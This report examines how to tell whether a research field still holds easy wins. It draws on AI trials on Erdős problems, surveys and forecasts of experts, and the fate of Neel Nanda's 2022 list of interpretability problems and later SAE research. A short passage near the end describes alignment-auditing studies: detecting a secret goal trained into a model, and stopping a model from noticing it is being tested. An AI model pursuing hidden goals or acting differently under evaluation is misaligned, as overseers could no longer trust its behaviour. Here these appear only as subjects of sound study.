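In May 2026 another Google DeepMind team tried all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then, and resolved nine for a few hundred dollars per problem. Some of the statements were parts or variants of a single problem, though, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems as unambiguously settled. In October OpenAI published results from an unreleased model it had given about 4,000 problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced 372 results, of which 63 percent were full solutions and 27 percent solved special cases.

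| Trial (2026) | What the system tried | New results | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, January | 700 problems listed as open | 4 or 5 | 0.6–0.7% |
| DeepMind's Lean agent, May | 353 formal statements | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 68 conjectures chosen for interest and difficulty | 2 | 2.9% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model, October | About 4,000 problems | About 234 full solutions | 5.9% |

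GPT-6 Astra did better on a list of especially difficult problems than Gemini did on nearly everything that was open, probably mainly because GPT-6 Astra was a much stronger system. Gemini's list should have been easier, since it contained many more obscure problems and people had removed some of the easiest problems before Bloom chose the 68. The trials also used different standards for success. Gemini could get credit for finding an old paper, while GPT-6 Astra had to produce a complete formal proof. The two percentages therefore don't show how much easier one list was than the other. Measuring that would require running the same system, with the same budget, on both lists.

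The October trial is the largest, but its total computing time per success, including failed attempts, is unknown. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that each successful result took ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, about three hours of computing on average. If each failure also took three hours, the 4,000 attempts would have used 12,000 hours, or about 51 for each full solution. If OpenAI let the model work longer on problems it couldn't solve, the true figure would be higher. An advisory group of mathematicians has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result.

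Even so, a success rate for 4,000 problems is far more informative than a list of successes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which appeared in August, described "a selection of ten results". Readers could see that the model had solved some very hard problems, but not how many others it had tried and failed to solve. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao made the same complaint about AI results in general: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

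### What "open" can mean

The trials show that a problem can stay on a list of open problems for at least four reasons, so a list of 685 doesn't necessarily mean that people have tried them all and failed.

Somebody may already have solved a problem that is listed as open. This was true of the ten problems that GPT-5 looked up and of most of the 13 that Gemini answered. Two amateurs, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, thought they had their first success on Christmas morning in 2025, when Barreto posted an AI-generated proof for Problem 333. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Liu (2026) points out in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that Problem 397 had appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians now post failed literature searches on Bloom's site. Bubeck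 and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists.

The problem may also be badly stated. GPT-5 found a misprint in one entry, and a quarter of the Gemini answers that experts graded were correct but didn't address the intended question. Problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which mathematicians can define in several ways. DeepMind's Lean agent proved the claim under one definition and disproved it under another, and the question remains open under a third. Clearing up a problem like this is useful, but the intended question may still be just as hard.

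Other problems are open because hardly anyone has worked on them. In January 2026, Barreto and Price found a genuinely new solution to Problem 728, and Liu describes the solution as minor and within reach of known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website made them popular. Feng and colleagues likewise conclude that the problems they settled had stayed open through "obscurity rather than difficulty". These are the easy wins advisers have in mind when they recommend neglected areas, but they were a small part of the list, and 687 of the 700 problems were still unsettled after Gemini had tried them all.

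Finally, a problem may be open because it is hard. Most of the 68 conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* had received a great deal of attention for decades, and every attempt failed on all but five. But a solution can be hard to find without being complicated. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any network with enough links must contain every possible tree (a connected network without loops) of a given size. Mathematicians proved many special cases over the next sixty years. Bloom calls GPT-6 Astra's proof of the full conjecture "surprisingly short and elegant".

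The number of open problems is therefore a poor measure of how many easy wins are left. It can also stay steady while people solve problems quickly. Between October 2025 and August 2026, the number of solved problems on Bloom's site rose from about 420 to 565, but the number of open ones fell only from 685 to 652 because Bloom kept adding more.

### How a better tool changes the stock

A new AI model can suddenly make a hard problem easy, as happened with Problem 74. In 1982 Erdős and two colleagues published this question about how many colours certain infinite networks need, and it was still open when Adamczewski and Bloom ran their trial. Four AI systems each tried it once with a $300 budget and failed. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all six of its attempts, for between $47 and $271. It also solved Problem 126 in all four attempts, for between $154 and $249. Once that model existed, anyone who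 could use it and write the problem down in Lean could have solved either problem for less than $300.

The new tools also let people with little training get results. Price dropped out of college and says he can't check the proofs he gets from language models, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who can. Bloom was surprised that, until May 2026, most of the new solutions came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models rather than from AI companies. By the definition of an easy win, Bloom's list had plenty of them in early 2026, though a beginner could have solved few of them a year earlier.

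Such wins can disappear almost as quickly. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, or five to six a month. Over the next ten months or so, the number of solved problems rose by about 14 a month, though some of those may already have been solved when Bloom added them, so the true rate may be lower. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them. That raises the question of what will be left for novices.

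The same thing has happened with famous problems. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. In November, as Liu recounts, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and released it in Lean. A trial's success rate therefore applies only to the tools available at the time. If every attempt on a list fails, that is good evidence that the list has no easy wins for people with those tools, but a new tool can make the result outdated within months.

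### What the trials leave out

Every list of problems is a selection. Most Erdős problems come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which suit language models better than other areas of mathematics do. Bloom's 68 conjectures reflect his own interests, and seven of them concern one kind of number set, so a single new idea might settle several. The Lean requirement excludes any question that is hard to express with the definitions in Lean's library. It may also make the systems look weaker than they are, because a system can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

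A list also leaves out questions that nobody has asked yet. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their trial measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate claim than to prove it. In a young field, many of the best results may come from noticing a question nobody else thought to ask. Even if a trial shows that every listed problem is out of reach, the field could still have easy wins of that kind.

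The biggest obstacle to running such a trial in AI safety is that no program can check an experiment's conclusions the way Lean checks a proof. For example, no program can certify that a feature in a neural network means what a researcher thinks it means. Experts can check results by hand, but this takes a lot of their time. The experts who graded Gemini's answers had to reject 187 to find 13 worth keeping, and mathematical proofs are easier to judge than experiments. First Proof shows one way to organise the checking. Its organisers collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published, ran four AI systems on them, and sent the 39 resulting proofs to 30 referees. Two or three referees judged each proof without knowing its source, and 7 of the 10 problems received at least one passing grade.

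### A trial for empirical questions

Somebody could adapt these methods to a list of experimental questions, such as an existing list of 200 open problems in interpretability. The organisers would first search the literature for answers to each question and rewrite any questions that are vague. They would write down in advance what counts as an answer, including a well-supported negative one. Outsiders could rate how valuable each answer would be, so that the final count excludes trivial results.

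The organisers would then draw 100 questions at random and assign each one to a newcomer with a stated amount of training, such as one year of machine learning. Every newcomer would get 40 hours and the same computing budget, and would have to report what happened even if nothing worked. The trial would take 4,000 hours in total, or about two years of work for one person. If 20 of the 100 attempts succeeded, the true success rate would probably lie between 13 and 29 percent. So the trial could distinguish a field with many easy wins from one with almost none, but not a success rate of 20 percent from one of 25 percent.

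The task would also have to be worded the same way for everyone. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. People may also give up sooner on a question with a reputation for being hard.

One attempt per question would miss some of the results within reach. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three attempts. Giving some questions to two or three newcomers would show how much the results depend on luck or skill, and allowing 160 hours instead of 40 for some questions would show how quickly returns fall as effort rises.

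False results are a greater danger than in mathematics. Suppose 10 of the 100 attempts produce a true answer, and referees wrongly accept 6 of the other 90. The organisers would count 16 successes, more than a third of them false. A separate team could reduce this risk by repeating each accepted experiment on new data or a different model. The organisers could also include a few decoys with nothing to find, such as a network with randomised weights, and count how often the referees accept a discovery in them.

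Before anyone started work, the organisers could ask experienced researchers to predict which questions the newcomers would answer. Comparing these predictions with the results would show how well those researchers can recognise an easy win.

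## How well can experts judge what is still easy?

Asking experienced researchers which problems are easy is much cheaper than paying newcomers to try them all. In most surveys, people rate areas of research or pick the most promising ones. In a few, they make forecasts, such as the chance that somebody will solve a named problem by a certain date.

An expert's judgment can be proved wrong only if it is a forecast. Suppose an expert rates an area four out of five for tractability and the area then stalls. The expert can say that funders gave it too little money, or that four never meant a breakthrough. An expert who gave a 70 percent chance of a solution by June can't use either excuse. Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if somebody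 solves the problem in time and 0.49 if nobody does. The best forecaster is the one with the lowest average score over many questions.

### What AI safety researchers find promising

The main surveys of AI safety researchers have asked for ratings or preferences. The most detailed is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The team divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, only 53 of them (about 10 percent) did so, making 546 assessments, or about five per area.

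Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

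Forecasting what new abilities larger models will have came first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous abilities. Theoretical work on how networks learn came last. Interpretability was spread across the ranking:

| Area | Rank of 76 | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 12 | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
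| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) |
| Changing pretraining to make models easier to interpret | 27 | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) |
| Developmental interpretability | 50 | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) |
| Interpretability foundations | 55 | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) |

Feature and circuit analysis, the area where most work on SAEs would naturally fall, had the second-widest disagreement of any area. None of the seven people who rated its importance were neutral, although their average of 3.43 suggests mild agreement. Only two sets of ratings fit the published average and variance. Either five people agreed that it was important and two strongly disagreed, or four agreed and three disagreed. A student who asked one of them for advice could have heard that the area was important or that it wasn't, depending on whom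 they asked.

People disagreed much less about validating and applying interpretability methods. Two leading teams, at Google DeepMind (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*) and Anthropic (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*), have since moved towards practical uses of interpretability. But the gap between 13th and 60th place could easily be due to chance, because so few people rated each area and their ratings of feature and circuit analysis varied so much.

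The top area's rank was also fragile. Three people rated its importance, and all gave it a five. If a fourth had given it a two, the area would have fallen to joint eighth. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

The survey also found that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area four or more on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal of "accessible, actionable opportunities", but it is weaker than it sounds because each person rated about ten areas on average. Even if a person had only a 25 percent chance of rating any one area four or more on both questions, about 94 percent of people who rated ten areas would rate at least one that highly.

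The tractability question doesn't measure easy wins either. Ten million dollars over two years could pay for 25 researchers at $200,000 a year each. An area could deserve a five because a team that size would transform it, even if it had nothing a student could finish in a month.

Respondents to earlier surveys rated interpretability more favourably. In 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research itself, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intended. On a scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising", they rated interpretability and evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) highest among broad approaches, and theoretical work near the bottom. AE Studio found its respondents by posting on two forums, so there is no response rate. Its staff suspected that people favoured interpretability and evaluations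 because progress there was tangible, easy to measure and prestigious. If they were right, the ratings partly reflected how publishable the work was.

In 17 interviews, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) likewise found the most excitement about mechanistic interpretability, governance research and evaluations that use only a model's outputs. Its write-up describes these as a loose set of conversations, not a representative sample.

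The 2024 and 2025 surveys reached different people and asked different questions, so they don't show that researchers lost faith in interpretability between those years. AE Studio treated interpretability as one broad approach, while O'Brien and colleagues split it into several areas whose results differed widely. People can be excited about a field as a whole and doubtful about most of its parts. Showing that opinion had changed would require asking the same people the same question twice.

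Surveys from 2026 have mostly covered topics other than how easy the remaining problems are. More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). At a summit for leaders in existential risk that year, the organisers asked attendees to choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15 percent chose technical AI safety research. Both results are weak evidence of how easy the research is, since someone can think a field has many solvable problems and still want the next dollar to go to policy.

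Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a 2026 AI security agenda, written with RAND and others, that drew on more than 20 experts and listed the most important priorities separately from the most cost-effective. The cost-effective ones were basic shared tools, such as assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents. Many of the most important ones were among the hardest to carry out. That fits the 2025 survey, in which access control scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Separate lists are more useful to a newcomer than a combined score, because multiplying importance by tractability can give an easy, minor problem the same rank as a hard, important one.

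### Asking experts about the past

Experts may judge finished work better than work still to come. In 2018 Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen published an article in *The Atlantic* that used scientists' opinions to measure whether discoveries had become less important. They asked scientists which of two Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own field had contributed more. A physicist might have to choose between the neutron and the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. In physics, 93 physicists from top departments judged 1,370 pairs, according to details quoted in Nanopolitan (2018), a blog that was sceptical of the article.

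Collison and Nielsen then worked out how often a discovery from one decade would be judged more important than one from another. They dated each discovery by when scientists made it rather than when it won the prize. Paired comparisons have an advantage over ratings here, because one person's four out of five may be another's three, but both can say which of two discoveries matters more.

*Science is getting harder*, from New Things Under the Sun, reports that physicists preferred discoveries made from the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new, to most later work. Chemists and medical researchers preferred discoveries from the second half of the century to those from the first, with no clear trend after 1950. The article argues that even a flat trend suggests science was getting harder. The number of scientists and papers grew greatly between 1950 and 1980, so each decade's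 best discoveries came from a larger pool and should have been better.

Critics have questioned both the judges and the prizes. The Wolf Report, a blog, doubts that the most eminent physicists would have spent time on a stranger's questionnaire. That is a fair concern, but it would explain the result only if the physicists who ignored the request rated recent work more highly than those who answered. Specialisation is a more serious problem. Every physicist learns about the neutron as a student, but few can judge a recent advance in someone else's specialty. Physics World's *Do citations take the shine off the Nobel prize* describes a citation study in which laureates stood out clearly from other leading scientists before 1945 but gradually stopped doing so, which the researchers attribute to the growing number of sub-disciplines.

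The survey also stopped at the 1980s, because only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize when it was done. Collison and Nielsen thought this was a bad sign, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). But Nobel committees may be waiting to see which results last, as UnHerd suggests, or working through a backlog of older discoveries before the discoverers die. New Things Under the Sun questions the backlog explanation, because committees still reward recent work when they think it important enough. Work on the gene-editing method CRISPR won a prize in 2020, less than ten years after the main discoveries.

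The 1,370 pairs also draw on a much smaller number of discoveries. There is only one physics prize a year, so each decade supplies roughly ten, and one or two extraordinary discoveries can raise the whole decade's rating. If the pairs were spread evenly over nine decades, each decade would appear in about 300 comparisons, enough to keep random error in the judging to about six percentage points either way, but that margin doesn't account for the small number of discoveries.

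Even if the physicists were right about how much the best discoveries mattered, their judgments don't show how hard those discoveries were to make. Perhaps only a few people could have made an era's biggest discoveries, while an era of modest discoveries may have had many that a student could have made. The method could still help in a young field. Researchers could compare pairs of results from different years, without seeing the dates, and say which was more valuable. If the organisers also recorded how long each result took and how experienced its authors were, they could see whether good results had started to need more work.

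### How accurate are experts about the future?

The best records of scored forecasts about research concern AI progress, where forecasts specify benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and dates. Todd (October 2026) checked 18 months of these forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting political events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

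Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports more favourable results. It scored predictions of where several benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025, and most of the median forecasts were close.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% by the end of 2025 (median) | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
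| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% by the end of 2025 (median) | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% by the end of 2025 (median) | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
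| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 | Todd |

The last row comes closest to a judgment of how hard a research problem is. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem like the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. Their median estimate was about 30 years. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had also been far off, giving a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights.

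Todd gives two reasons for his other errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, but he had treated it like going from 10 to 12. After correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025, he made better forecasts.

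Someone judging a young research field could make the same mistake by assuming that low scores will stay low. If a tool helped newcomers go from solving 2 percent of a list of problems last year to 4 percent this year, and the tool keeps improving, they could solve most of the list within a few years.

Other records confirm that people underestimated AI, but only in some respects. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a large forecasting tournament on existential risk underestimated how well language models would do on three well-known benchmarks, and that superforecasters were further off than the others. An analysis on Open Philanthropy's website found that forecasters in a tournament with prizes for accuracy on the forecasting site Metaculus also underestimated benchmark progress, but overestimated growth in computing power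 and in bibliometric measures, such as the number of papers. Someone who raised every forecast to correct for underestimating models would have made the forecasts about papers less accurate.

Experts' forecasts have sometimes been about right and sometimes too optimistic. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed forecasts that 352 AI scientists had made about six years earlier for when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged them "just right" on the broadest summary. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two members of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, checked its predictions for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

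Scored forecasts therefore give students no simple way to correct an expert's opinion. They do suggest that experts are better at extending a recent trend for a year than at predicting how long a hard problem will stay unsolved. They also show why averaging many opinions may not help. Errors tend to cancel out when people guess independently, but if a thousand researchers all expect a tool to improve slowly and it improves quickly, they will all be wrong in the same direction.

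Predicting what AI will do is also different from predicting what a newcomer can do. Benchmarks have fixed questions and clear scores, and many people watch them. There is less evidence on predictions about research itself. Structural biologists badly overestimated their chances of being scooped, even though the question was about their own work. Thomas Bloom did better when he selected 68 hard Erdős problems, of which AI solved only five. Yet one of the five, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had a short proof, which shows that experts can know a problem has resisted everyone so far without knowing how close it is to being solved.

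### Who answers, and what they want to be true

Surveys of a research field mostly reach people who had some success in it. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, mainly invited first authors on important papers in each area. This is a sensible way to find people who know the subject, but it leaves out those who found nothing and left the field.

Asking only the people who stayed in a field can make early success look much more common than it was. Suppose 100 people enter a field and 30 of them get a good result within a year. Of those 30, 27 stay, while only 14 of the other 70 do. If you surveyed the 41 people still in the field, about two thirds would report an early success even if they all answered accurately, although the true rate for newcomers was 30 percent.

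Failed work is hard to catalogue afterwards. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) planned a long list to honour people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that didn't work out, but gave up because it felt uncomfortable to include or exclude anyone's work without a more thorough analysis. Braun also argues that jobs and funding favour less ambitious problems. If that is right, experts will have seen fewer attempts at ambitious problems than at safer ones, so they will be less reliable at judging which ambitious problems are feasible.

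People may also rate their own area too highly. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to stick to areas they knew, partly in the hope that any favouritism would then be about equal across areas. Because the survey was anonymous, they couldn't check whether it was. Higher ratings from insiders than from outsiders wouldn't by themselves prove bias, since insiders might know about opportunities that outsiders had missed. Asking insiders and outsiders for forecasts, then comparing these with what happened, would help show whether insiders' optimism came from knowledge or bias.

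Experts who aren't recruiting also have financial and reputational reasons to sound optimistic. In a passage reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, Collison and Nielsen suggest that some scientists avoid admitting to diminishing returns because they want more research funding. Pessimists can have a stake too. The journalist John Horgan predicted in his 1996 book *The End of Science* that there would be no more great revelations. In Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, he argues that the growing delay before physicists win Nobel Prizes supports the book.

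Respondents also think about how their answers will look. In a discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person recalls feeling uneasy about giving honest probabilities in a 2020 survey of safety researchers. They had also noticed that they stated unusually low chances of transformative AI to people who might find high ones off-putting. An adviser could unintentionally adjust an answer for a nervous student too, most likely by making it more encouraging.

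### A survey that events could score

A better survey would ask about named problems instead of whole areas. It could use the 100 interpretability questions from the earlier newcomer trial. For each question, respondents would estimate the probability that a newcomer reaches an answer that referees accept. The organisers would fix the budget and scoring date in advance and state which AI tools newcomers may use, since a forecast for a student working alone could be badly wrong for one with a strong AI assistant.

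Each forecast is conditional on somebody attempting the question, so nobody can score it if the question goes untried. If researchers choose which questions to attempt, the scores will mostly cover the ones they expected to solve. The organisers could instead collect forecasts for all 100 questions, then draw 30 at random for newcomers to attempt. Respondents wouldn't know which 30 in advance, so they would have to take every question seriously.

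A Brier score can show whether an expert knows more than the average success rate. Suppose newcomers try all 100 questions and answer 20 of them. Someone who had predicted a 20 percent chance of success for every question would score 0.16. A well-informed expert might have predicted 60 percent for 20 of the questions and 10 percent for the other 80. If newcomers answered 12 of the first group and 8 of the second, that expert would get a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.12.

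Now suppose a more optimistic expert picked the same 20 questions but gave them 90 percent and the rest 40 percent. This expert would be just as good as the previous one at telling easier questions from harder ones, but would score 0.21, worse than the person who said 20 percent every time. A student already in the field could safely use the optimistic expert's list to choose a project, but the forecasts would mislead a student deciding whether to join, because they imply that newcomers would answer 50 of the questions when they answered 20.

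Respondents should include people who work on the topic, researchers from neighbouring fields and people who tried the field and left. The last group is the hardest to find, but training programmes could help locate them. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects the projects and mentors that four AI safety fellowships had listed publicly, and describes each project as a bet by its mentor. A year later, someone could contact everyone who took up one of those projects, including those who produced nothing, and ask what happened and what they would now forecast for similar problems.

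AI systems could answer the same questions at little cost, which would provide a useful baseline. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that it is still unclear how well they handle conditional ones. If experienced researchers couldn't beat an AI forecaster that had read only the published papers, a student would have little reason to prefer their guesses about which problems are easy. If the researchers could beat it, the questions where they did best would show what they had learned from doing research.

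## Was interpretability full of easy wins, as newcomers were told in 2022?

At the end of 2022 Neel Nanda, a former Anthropic researcher who now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, published a long list of open problems for newcomers to the field. He described a "very young field, full of low-hanging fruit", and told readers they could make progress on interesting problems without much experience. Nanda named the problems and estimated how long they would take, which makes his claim easier to check than most claims of this kind.

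Nanda graded each problem from A to D and called the grades rough, subjective guesses. A beginner with some training could probably finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, while a B problem would take at least several weeks. C problems were harder or vaguer and could fill an internship of two to three months. D problems were exciting but only roughly sketched.

He promised less than "low-hanging fruit" suggests, saying only that the results might have a big impact and warning that good research is a difficult skill that takes years to learn. He also told beginners that a failed project was a win if they gained skills from it. Almost nobody could fail by that standard, so a fairer test is whether newcomers got results that were publishable, true or useful.

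Despite its title, *200 COP in MI* contains more than 200 problems. Kunvar Thaman's searchable version has 339 in nine categories, and about a fifth of the problems are graded A. Nanda knew some of the categories much better than others. He described his suggestions in the chapter on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it) as "fairly uninformed takes".

### Who took up the problems

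Jay Bailey, one of Nanda's readers, put the problems into a public spreadsheet. The announcement, *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, asked people to report finished work and work in progress, partly to avoid duplication. The table counts the entries for the first 98 problems in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. The latest of these entries dates from May 2025.

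| Grade | Problems | Someone signed up or posted work | Someone posted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| B | 46 | 11 | 8 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed, such as B–C | 19 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 98 | 28 | 19 |

One of the eight A results is ambiguous, because somebody typed links over the description of the problem.

After more than two years, people had taken up 85 percent of the A problems but only 20 percent of the rest. The easiest problems went first, as in the forager and coupon-collector models. Few A problems in this part of the list were left for someone who wanted a two-week project, but dozens of harder ones were still open to anyone with three months.

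These counts are minimums, since nobody had to report their work. They are also weak evidence of how hard the problems were. Nine problems have a name beside them but no result, and those people may have failed, lost interest or forgotten to update the sheet. Some gave the date they signed up, but the sheet didn't record how many hours they spent, so nobody can check Nanda's time estimates.

Five of the 19 problems with posted work link to research papers, including one on how language models recall facts and one on how they continue sequences such as the days of the week. The others link to blog posts, code, hackathon entries and a student's final project for a course. Not all of this work began with the list. For example, someone noted beside a problem about training one network on several tasks that an existing paper "may tackle the problem". Some answers covered more than one problem,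 such as Philip Quirke's explanation of how a small network adds numbers, which appears beside two.

Beginners strongly preferred problems about networks trained on simple algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the larger of two numbers. They took up 13 of the 33 problems of this kind, but only one of the 23 about very small language models. Algorithmic problems appeal to beginners because they can know what the right answer looks like before they examine the network. Nanda had warned in 2022 that these problems were less useful. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that some people were still interpreting small algorithmic tasks, as had been popular three years earlier, and that he no longer thought this was very productive.

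A few people did much of the work that anyone advertised. Thaman's version of the list names people working on only 12 of the 339 problems, and Thaman is named on five. All five concern superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Experiments in Superposition*, a report by Thaman, Rigg and colleagues that grew out of the list, describes four projects: reproducing earlier results on toy networks, looking for superposition in small language models, studying it in a network that adds numbers, and building a tool for browsing neurons. Nanda, a co-author, had said beginners could do roughly this kind of work.

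### How the list went out of date

In a note added to the list in July 2024, Nanda wrote that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, partly because it didn't cover sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which he considered one of the more interesting areas. Another interpretability team published its own list of projects when Nanda's was about a year and a half old. The team wrote that his list had been very useful to people entering the field but that many of its ideas were no longer at the frontier.

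SAEs had spread quickly. Two teams published SAEs for language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023, one at Anthropic and the other led by Hoagy Cunningham, who later joined the company. In January 2024, Olah, Carter and colleagues at Anthropic said that their results with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, had influenced their priorities for the coming months. Nanda also made SAEs his team's focus, and said in a talk, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, that he was particularly excited about them.

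SAEs made many of the old problems less worth solving. The largest category on Nanda's list has 63 problems, most of them about what individual neurons respond to, and 25 of these have an A grade. SAEs were meant to replace neurons with better units, so a catalogue of interesting neurons became less useful. A field can therefore lose easy wins even if nobody solves the problems. Counting the unanswered problems in 2024 would have overestimated how many good ones were left.

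New easy wins replaced the earlier ones because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were new, so almost anything a researcher tried with one was a first. A student could change the design slightly and report a better score, or apply an SAE to a task nobody had tried. By 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues could survey 138 studies.

### What SAE research found

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). At first they tried to improve the trade-off between how accurately an SAE reconstructs a network's activations and how few features it uses. They succeeded, but Nanda (2025) admitted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024.

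A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but no one expected to achieve it. Nobody knew how large an error was acceptable, or what a researcher could do with an SAE whose error was 10 percent lower. Papers could report steadily lower errors whether or not SAEs were becoming more useful.

The team learned more once they tested SAEs on specific tasks against simpler methods. One of these is a linear probe, which takes labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and finds a weighted sum of the activations that separates them. Another is a steering vector. To make one, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts and subtracts one set of activations from the other:

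v = h(prompt with the concept) − h(prompt without it)

Subtracting αv from the model's activations h while it runs weakens the concept. The number α sets how strong the effect is.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team published in December 2025, describes how SAEs had done on a range of tasks:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Recognise a known concept in unfamiliar kinds of text | SAE-based probes were generally no more reliable than ordinary ones |
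| Make a model forget something | SAEs did poorly |
| Stop a model from noticing that it is being tested | SAEs did not beat a steering vector made from one pair of prompts |
| Find a goal that other researchers had trained into a model | SAEs helped |
| Explain why a model invents facts | SAEs revealed features that track whether the model knows about a person or thing |

SAEs did well when researchers didn't know what to look for, but badly when they already knew which concept they wanted and could collect examples of it. This makes sense because probes, unlike SAEs, need labelled examples.

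The test with the hidden goal is the most encouraging result for SAEs. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked several teams, only some of which could use SAEs, to discover it. Most teams succeeded. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one member of the winning team, which had SAEs, was working in New York and finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. Those colleagues formed a separate team and did less well. With so few teams, though, it is hard to know how much of the win came from SAEs and how much from one fast researcher.

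Nanda's team cut back its work on SAEs in early 2025. They still thought SAEs were useful, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them. In a September 2025 guide for newcomers, Nanda wrote that the field was at the "tail end of a fad" for incremental SAE research. He meant papers that made small changes to the design, showed for the first time that an SAE could do something, or tried one on a task just to see what happened. He had worked on some of these papers himself, and thought they had made sense while SAEs might still transform the field and each new paper taught researchers something.

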